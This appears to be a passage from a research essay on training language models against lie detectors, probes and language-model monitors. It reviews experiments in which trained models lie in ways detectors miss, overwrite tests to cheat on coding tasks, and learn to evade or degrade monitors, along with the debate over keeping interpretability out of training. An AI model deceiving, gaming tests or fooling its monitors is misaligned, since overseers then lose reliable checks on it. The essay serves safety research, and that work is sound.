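The table shows this optimum for two values of β.

| Reply | Average reward | Share at the start | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.00 | 90% | 96.3% | 7.6% |
| Lie caught 95% of the time | −0.85 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Lie caught 10% of the time | 1.70 | 1% | 2.2% | 92.4% |

Training at β = 1 cuts lies from 10% of replies to under 4%. But lies of the kind the detector rarely catches have doubled, and the detector now catches only 45% of the lies that remain. At β = 0.2, these rarely caught lies still make up only 27% of replies, but at β = 0.1, nearly every reply is a lie and the detector catches a tenth of them.

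Suppose the developers improve the detector so that it catches the rare kind of lie 25% of the time instead of 10%. Its overall true positive rate on the starting model rises only from 86.5% to 88%, but at β = 0.1, the share of these lies in the optimal policy falls from 92% to 12%. The overall rate is a poor guide to what training will do because it depends mostly on the lies the model already tells most often.

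This sensitivity may help explain a result that puzzled Cundy and Gleave. In some runs, they trained a more precise reward model on the rewards themselves instead of on preferences. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's share of lies rose from about 25% to 90%. They thought it unlikely that the change in the reward model alone could have caused such a large increase in lying. But when the policy depends exponentially on rewards, a modest improvement in the reward model can have that effect.

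The values of β in the example can't be compared directly with those in the experiment, where GRPO rescaled the rewards within each group. Training may also stop well before it reaches the optimum. And the formula only multiplies starting probabilities, so a lie that starts at zero stays at zero. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, makes the same point about a brain-like system whose rewards don't directly alter the beliefs that a probe reads. Such training wouldn't produce an undetectable deception from nothing, but it would reinforce one that occurred by chance. Byrnes adds that the system could also learn one gradually, if a partly successful deception earned some reward. A language model gives almost every possible text some small probability, so developers can't count on a lie's starting probability being exactly zero.

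### Why DPO produced fewer lies

Under DPO, policies lied in less than 25% of their replies at realistic true positive rates, and this share rose gradually as the detector got worse. A policy trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its replies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the share stayed below 10% even when β was very small.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. Their GRPO policy wrote eight replies to each question and received a separate reward for each reply, so it could learn which wordings escaped the detector. DPO trains on one fixed pair of replies per question, and the two replies differ in many ways, so it's hard to tell why one was preferred. At a true positive rate of 82%, by the formula, raters prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, so a policy that lied in 15% of its replies may have learned roughly how often raters prefer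 lies but not which ones.

That protection is useful, but it comes from the method's failure to learn something. Developers usually choose methods such as GRPO because they learn more. The dataset doesn't measure how helpful replies are, so the experiment can't show what developers would lose by using DPO instead. With a very good detector, GRPO also produced an honest policy.

### The cost of checking lies

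The reward still favours undetected lies, so developers might question using a detector instead of having experts check replies at random. Cundy and Gleave compared the two approaches for 120,000 replies, a tenth of them lies. A detector trained on about 300 lies would catch 80% of lies and flag 5% of truthful replies. Finding the 300 lies would take 3,000 expert checks, and reviewing everything the detector flags would take another 15,000.

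If the experts instead spent all 18,000 checks on randomly chosen replies, they would catch only 15% of the lies. A lie would then earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average, which is more than the truth earns. If the detector chose which replies they reviewed, a lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. This calculation assumes that the policy doesn't learn which lies get past the detector, but in the failed GRPO runs it did. Still, the calculation shows why the method would tempt a developer with a limited budget for checking.

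Developers could also skip the review and penalise every reply that the detector flags, including truthful ones, which is closer to an ordinary probe-based reward. In the main experiment, where the detector caught 80% of lies, this would have avoided about 48,600 expert checks. Preliminary results were similar to those with review when the detector caught fewer than 90% of lies. Above that, lying became more common again, so a more sensitive threshold isn't always safer without review. One policy trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied much more than expected. False alarms may have caused the increase. To catch almost every lie, the detector has to flag many truthful replies, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that these extra examples helped the reward model learn what the detector responds to.

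### Changed wording and changed activations

Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original Llama, both to label the data and to test the policies. Because that model was frozen, a policy could evade the detector only through the text it wrote, so these are obfuscated policies rather than obfuscated activations.

The evasion was also incomplete. Most lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector scored just low enough to pass the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A stricter threshold would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms. At the smallest β tested, every reply followed the same template, which anyone reading a few replies would probably notice.

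Training against a probe can also change the model's activations. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which some models trained against activation detectors kept the unwanted behaviour, but their activations stopped triggering the detector. Their own coding experiments, in which the model could overwrite the tests, produced both kinds of obfuscation. In every run that penalised the model for triggering the probe, cheating first spread through outputs that the probe would have misjudged from the start. The activations shifted later, when cheating was already common.

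This result is relevant to the dispute over detached probes because the training algorithm never differentiated through the probe. A penalty alone was enough to move the activations in the direction that lowered the probe's score. Some of that movement may have come with the new behaviour. But the order of events suggests that a developer who checks only for altered activations could miss the start of the problem.

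### A benchmark for cheating in code

The coding task comes from an earlier project, *Steering RL Training* (2025), which compared several ways to stop a model from cheating during reward training. Aria Wong, the first author of the later paper, ran it on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The prompt included the name of the function that would run the tests, but not the fact that the model could replace it. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without a safeguard, it found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it cheated on about 79% of the test problems.

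Wong trained a linear probe on examples of cheating and used it in two ways. In one, the model lost 3 points whenever the probe flagged an answer, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. In the other, called screening, training ignored the flagged answers. Wong ran each version with three random seeds.

| Monitor | Runs that learned to cheat, with a penalty | Runs that learned to cheat, with screening |
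|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Language-model judge | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With the probe penalty, at most three of the roughly 51,200 answers in each run cheated successfully, and at most ten others tried to replace the test function. At the untrained model's rate, there would have been about 46 such answers, so the penalty seems to have suppressed even the small amount of cheating the model did before training.

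The probe was only about 80% accurate during these runs, yet it did better than a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. With the simulated monitor, one run in three learned to cheat. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have caught more of the cheating despite its lower accuracy. Accuracy was measured over all answers, and almost none of the answers in the probe runs cheated, so 80% accuracy means that the probe wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest answers. It is almost no guide to how much cheating the probe would have caught, whereas the simulated monitor missed a tenth of the cheating by design.

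Those misses were enough to make cheating worthwhile. The rewards were the same as in the later paper, so cheating that the monitor caught with probability t earned 3.5 − 3t on average. An honest answer that failed the tests earned 0.5, so on a problem that the model couldn't solve, cheating earned more than failing honestly unless the monitor caught it every time. With a penalty of 4, cheating would have earned 3.5 − 4t, which is below 0.5 whenever t is above 0.75. But a larger penalty also takes more reward away from honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake, and less accurate monitors already made the model worse at coding.

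The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, shows the same difference between accuracy and detection. It was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Using the judge as a penalty prevented cheating in all three runs, although the model learned less about coding than with the probe.

### Why screening failed more often

A penalty gives cheating a lower reward than an ordinary failure, while screening only removes the reward for cheating. When Wong screened with a monitor that made no mistakes, the model still cheated on 0.9% of test problems. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function didn't count as cheating, so they could still be rewarded. These answers became more common, and some real cheating appeared alongside them.

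Screening with an imperfect monitor can also reinforce the cheating that the monitor misses. In the probe run that failed, the monitor became less accurate and flagged more than half of the answers. The model then learned from the few that were left, and the cheating answers among them had a large effect because correct solutions were rare. By the end, most of the answers that passed the screening involved cheating.

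This could happen without the model adapting to the monitor, but there were some signs that it did. In the runs where cheating took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In the others, it fell only slightly or improved. *Steering RL Training* found changes in the answers that might have helped them avoid detection by the probe in one run and by the judge in another. Cheating took hold in so few runs that this evidence is only suggestive.

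The project also tried a method with no monitor. The model was trained with a system prompt that described exploiting the tests as acceptable, and Wong then removed the prompt, hoping the model would stop cheating. The results ranged from almost no cheating to nearly as much as with no safeguard. The prompt that reduced cheating the most also harmed the model's coding the most.

A run with the probe took about three and a half hours on five GPUs and cost around $60. According to Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, a request to fund the work, the whole project cost $7,909, including $884 for calls to the judge.

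### Ten seeds instead of three

Three seeds were a reasonable choice at $60 a run, but they are too few to show that a method is reliable. Even if half of all runs with the probe penalty ended in cheating, there would be a one-in-eight chance of seeing no cheating in three runs.

The later paper by Wong and colleagues used ten seeds and doubled the training to 400 steps. This time, the model learned to cheat in most runs with a probe penalty, and the trained model was slightly worse at coding than before training. The two projects used different probes, so this isn't necessarily a failed replication. The first project's probe was trained on examples of cheating on the same kind of problem, including the same loophole. The later paper's standard probe was trained on other datasets, as it would have to be if developers didn't know in advance which loophole the model would find.

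Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from their own earlier runs. Training against this probe suppressed cheating, but the probe's scores stayed stable only in repeats of the three runs that had supplied the examples. In seven runs with new seeds, the same text scored 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a shift of 0.24 for the standard probe, which failed. So a run's outputs can look successful while the probe is losing its ability to detect cheating, and the suppression might not have lasted with longer training.

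Larger or more frequent penalties don't straightforwardly solve this. Wong and colleagues found that stronger interventions suppressed more cheating but were also more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. This may be because, under the reward formula, a larger penalty lowers the value only of cheating that the monitor catches.

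## Should interpretability tools be kept out of training?

Developers who train a model against a probe may lose the probe as a way to check that model. Some people therefore think developers should use interpretability only to examine models, never to train them. The best-known version of this view is from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He describes a model that produces an output X by some method M, which people study with a technique T. He argues that developers can train on X but should never train on M or T, because they need T to detect misbehavior.

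Zvi was responding to an experiment on text, not on activations. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a language model could catch cheating by reading another model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When OpenAI penalised suspicious reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intent. Zvi extended the lesson to interpretability in general, and the later dispute is largely about whether it applies there.

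### The case for abstaining

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took a slightly different position. Yudelson's *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* quotes him as saying that developers need some held-out test of "what the model is really thinking" and must not train on that test or anything remotely similar. This permits training on some internal measures, provided that a sufficiently different one is held out.

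The case for keeping all internals out of training rests on four claims. First, developers need a check that training hasn't shaped, because a model trained to score well on a measure will do so whether or not it has the property being measured. Second, developers already train on outputs, which also affects the written reasoning, so activations are the only place left for such a check. Third, training on one internal measure makes that measure, and perhaps others like it, unreliable. Fourth, laboratories adopt useful techniques before anyone has shown that they do harm, so even research on this kind of training is risky. The first three claims are reasons to keep such methods out of the largest models, but only the fourth is a reason to object to experiments on small ones.

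In February 2026, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the experiments in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether using the methods on frontier models would do more good than harm, and he wants research to settle the question.

### Are internals a special case?

Nanda points out that all training optimises some proxy for the desired behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs, so he sees no reason in principle to forbid it for internals. Internals may even be a better place to specify some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than because someone is watching.

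A critic in the comments replied that developers need a detector they haven't used in training. Developers who train on outputs can still check the earlier stages that produced them, first the written reasoning and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no earlier stage to check.

A defender objected that this reply treats a model's internals as a single thing. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work. If all probes fail, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might work. Training against a probe for one concept may also leave other concepts readable. The defender admitted that everything might be fragile, but didn't want people to abandon the research on an untested assumption.

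Another comment in the thread cited ordinary reward models as a precedent, since many are close to linear probes and interpretability still works on models trained with them. But a reward model is usually separate from the policy, so the precedent supports running a probe on a frozen copy and is much weaker evidence for using one on the middle layers of the model being trained.

Nanda also questions how much developers would lose if training made these tools less reliable. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports published with new models, to be experimental. Truth probes have failed on negated sentences and role-play, which supports his caution. But a test that isn't good enough to certify a model as safe can still be worth protecting, because it can lead developers to a problem that they then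 confirm in some other way.

### The easiest path

Training tends to find the easiest solution to reach. Nanda argues that an intervention has to be very robust if a model can do well only by defeating it, but if the model can also do well in an acceptable way, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than learning the acceptable solution.

His example is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a 2025 method that he helped develop. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The examples are consistent with two lessons: write insecure code, or be malicious in general. Experimenters find directions in the activations that go with the broader concept. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of the activations that lies along each direction. For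 activations h and a direction v of length 1, this is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing h's component along v leaves (0, 4). The model can't use the removed component to fit the examples, but it can still fit them by learning the narrow lesson. After training, the experimenters stop removing the component. Nanda says this method "seems to somewhat work". CAFT doesn't give the model a score to raise, so it supports probe-based rewards only indirectly. The hallucination experiment is a closer test because Gemma could earn a good reward by admitting that it didn't know.

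An example in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* shows when the argument fails. A model trained on many texts that do basic maths in the style of a pirate gets better at maths but also learns to always talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to keep only the maths. Removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model can't predict the texts without the style and finds another way to represent it. Goodfire calls its alternative "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient). It says algorithms exist that can separate the two lessons and lists CAFT among its inspirations, but doesn't say which algorithm would work here.

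A critic in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* answered that choosing among the parts of a gradient would help only if developers could correctly interpret all of them. Otherwise, the training pressure would shift to the parts they don't understand. This objection fits the pirate texts, which keep pushing the model toward the style whichever parts the developers remove. It is too strong for the insecure code, because a model that has learned only to write insecure code already fits the examples, and becoming malicious would barely improve the fit.

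So the argument depends on whether defeating the intervention would still earn the model more reward once it had learned the wanted behaviour. In OpenAI's experiments, as Zvi recounts them, it did. Penalising suspicious reasoning at first produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before, but with further training the model learned to fool the monitor. Zvi's explanation is that not cheating is easier to discover than cheating undetected, but cheating undetected earns more reward. If so, the penalty only delays undetected cheating. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* adds that using a probe's score as a plain reward may give the model longer to find lies the probe misses, because it removes detected lies more slowly than differentiating through the probe would.

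### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire accepts that training on interpretability threatens its value as an independent check, and suggests using different tools for the two jobs. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release runs once and can be slow and thorough. Developers might train with sparse autoencoders and test with activation oracles, or with AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. Goodfire says this might fail because the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so they could all miss an activation pattern that breaks it.

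Yudelson tested whether held-out measures stay reliable, using Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on coding problems. The model could see the test that its program had to pass, so it could cheat by writing in the expected answer. There were two kinds of monitor: linear probes that read the model's text through a frozen copy, and language models that rated how suspicious the text was. Yudelson trained the model against one monitor at a time and measured what happened to the others. Apart from a small bonus for short answers, the reward was

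reward = (1 if the test passes, otherwise 0) − λ × suspicion score

Models that stayed honest passed at most about 60% of the tests. If cheating always passes, then at λ = 1 it gets more reward than honest code whenever the monitor scores it less than 0.4 higher. At λ = 0.5, which Yudelson also tried, that threshold rises to 0.8. This is the unfavourable case for the easiest-path argument, because models can be honest but get less reward for it.

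Yudelson separates two ways in which a monitor can get worse. The model evades a monitor if its cheating comes to look less suspicious. The monitor degrades if it can no longer tell cheating from honest work. The measure of degradation is

d′ = (average score for cheating − average score for honest work) / standard deviation

Suppose cheating scores 0.6 on a monitor on average and honest code scores 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so d′ is 4. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 catches 98% of the cheating. Now suppose training lowers both averages by 0.1. The old threshold catches only half of the cheating, but d′ is still 4, and a threshold of 0.4 catches 98% again. The model has evaded the monitor without degrading its ability to separate cheating from honest code. Yudelson found tentative signs that evasion carries over to held-out monitors more readily than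 degradation does. If so, developers could restore some held-out monitors by resetting their thresholds after training.

Training against one monitor sometimes made others worse too. Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors worse at recognising cheating, and may have affected them more than it affected the other probe. Training against a weak language-model monitor made the probes worse. A strong monitor was very hard to fool, and training against it tended to improve the others. Yudelson couldn't have predicted even the direction of some of these effects.

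In one run against a weak monitor, the model wrote hundreds of times that its code was perfect and excellent. The weak monitors stopped detecting cheating. A strong monitor still caught it, but also rated honest code as more suspicious, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes scored everything as suspicious, so they could no longer separate cheating from honest code. The model wasn't trained against the probes in that run, and they ran on a frozen copy of it, so the change in its text alone made them fail.

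The experiments used one starting model and one coding environment, and many of the error bars are wide. Yudelson thinks that a lab that trained with language-model monitors and tested with probes, or the reverse, would often be fine. But the lab would need some evidence or theory that its held-out test still worked, and different kinds of tool can fail together.

### Abstaining doesn't guarantee a clean test

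Most of Yudelson's monitors also got slightly worse when the reward included no monitor. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found a much larger effect in the same kind of environment. After ordinary reward training, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on examples of the cheating recognised it perfectly. Developers who keep interpretability out of training may therefore still have to refit their probes, which requires labelled examples of the behaviour they are looking for.

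Developers also influence a model whenever they act on a test's results. Zvi quotes a fable by the researcher Davidad in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients, and Toad objects that selection pressure remains. If a monitor reveals a flaw in the training environment and developers fix it, cheating that the monitor can't detect is more likely to survive. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it at the time.

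The size of the problem depends on how hard it is to get a good model. Suppose an audit misses 5% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, and developers retrain until a model passes. If half of their attempts produce dangerous models, about 5% of the models that pass will be dangerous. If 99% do, the figure is 83%. Reward training selects among rollouts at every step, so it can exploit a test's mistakes far faster than repeating an audit a few times would, though the difference is one of degree. Yudelson recommends checking held-out measures several times during a run, because they usually degrade gradually, but warns that developers could end up optimising for those checks as well.

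### Fixed or regularly retrained probes

Nanda thinks regularly retraining the probe would probably make the method more effective, but he worries that it would eventually leave the model with concepts that no probe can read.

A commenter asked why the danger should grow. Training against a probe has three possible results: the model behaves better and its concepts stay where they were, the concepts move but a new probe can still detect them, or they move where no new probe can detect them. Nanda already accepts the risk of the third result when he trains against a fixed probe. The commenter argued that if the second result occurs, the next round carries roughly the same risk, because training that moved the concepts linearly once will probably do so again.

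The reply was that repeatedly retraining the probe puts much more pressure on the concept's readability. A fixed probe stops exerting this pressure once the model has moved the concept out of its reach. Even if the commenter is right about each round, the risk accumulates over many rounds. If each round had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of losing the concept for good, the chance of losing it within 50 rounds would be 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

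The benefit of retraining is uncertain too. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which used the probe's score as a plain reward, periodic retraining made little difference to how often the resulting models were honest. A developer in that situation would be accepting the extra risk for little benefit.

### Written reasoning

Both sides in the debate draw on OpenAI's results, but activations and written reasoning differ in ways that affect what developers stand to lose. Anyone can read a chain of thought, and doing so has already exposed cheating in real coding tasks. One defender of research on internals said this made the case for protecting it much easier to win. Reading activations requires a tool, and the defender thought such tools hadn't yet done anything important, apart from probes that detect misuse.

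Probes are also easier to replace than text monitors. After training, developers can fit a new probe on other layers or other data, but a new monitor that reads only the text won't recover a computation that has moved out of the written reasoning and into the activations. Yudelson's results suggest the same, since a model that learned to evade a weak monitor reading only its final answers also evaded it well when that monitor read its reasoning, and vice versa.

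This seems to favor training on a probe, but a penalty from a probe also changes what the model writes, and in Yudelson's experiments it made the language-model monitors less reliable. Leaving the written reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays informative either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Zvi quotes, warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception there.

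OpenAI recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of frontier models. The AI safety advocate Jeffrey Ladish said at the time that Anthropic had the same policy. A critic commenting on Nanda's post thought practice was less strict. The critic said that Anthropic had originally optimised against written reasoning and that OpenAI still did so through deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules. The critic added that OpenAI had not shown that this reasoning stayed honest. These policies cover text and do not specify what either company does with activations.

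### Who has to show harm?

Based on this history, the same critic predicted that if a probe of a model's internals seemed to stop the model from cheating, laboratories would use it unless somebody had already proved that it taught concealment. The critic called this a "completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof" and expected it to apply to anything that helped with capabilities or deployment.

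Nanda expected practical obstacles to keep model internals out of training for some time, because he thought that adding them to frontier laboratories' highly optimised training systems would be "a massive pain". Commenters replied that developers could run the finished text through the model again, read the probe and add its score to the reward. One estimated that the changes would take a few days at most. A defender of Nanda's view conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying, but said it still wouldn't be worth the trouble without a substantial gain. Inconvenience is therefore weak protection against this method, which Prasad and colleagues used.

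The defender also argued that outsiders could easily run the experiments to expose a harmful technique, even if the company selling it did not. The defender wanted critics to show that the technique had failed at its job or had broken an interpretability tool that people needed. Showing that activations had changed would not be enough. This standard is hard to meet because the tools most worth protecting may not be fully developed yet.

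Part of the argument was about Goodfire's business. Critics suspected that it planned to help frontier laboratories train on model internals, since they couldn't see how else it would earn the profits its investors expected. Others replied that a laboratory could reproduce the methods itself, and that companies adapting open models were more likely customers. Goodfire says in its essay that its proposals for keeping a valid test are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

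### Proposed conditions of use

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* sets the strictest condition. He calls the straightforward version of such training for language models "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. He defends the approach only for a particular brain-like design.

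*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes allowing training on a model's internals but restricting what developers could conclude from it. They would run their safety evaluations on the version from before the training and trust the new version no more than the old one. They would also have to publish the old version and make it just as available as the new one. Outsiders could then study the old version, and developers could go back to it if the training did harm. But the training could never give anyone a reason to trust a model more, which removes much of the point of using it for safety. Evaluating the old version also can't reveal faults that the training introduced.

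Kokotajlo's condition is less restrictive, because developers could learn from the new model as long as they kept a sufficiently different test. Yudelson's results make the condition harder to satisfy than it sounds. Before a run, developers would need evidence that the held-out measure will still work after they train against the chosen one, ideally from smaller runs in which they know the right answers.

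Nanda would also distinguish between uses. He guesses that training a model to write code with fewer unnecessary error handlers, or to adapt better to a user's language and culture, would do little damage to audits for deception. Training against cheating is more likely to interfere with those audits, because cheating and deception may share internal concepts. If he is right, the uses most strongly motivated by safety are also the most likely to damage safety tests.
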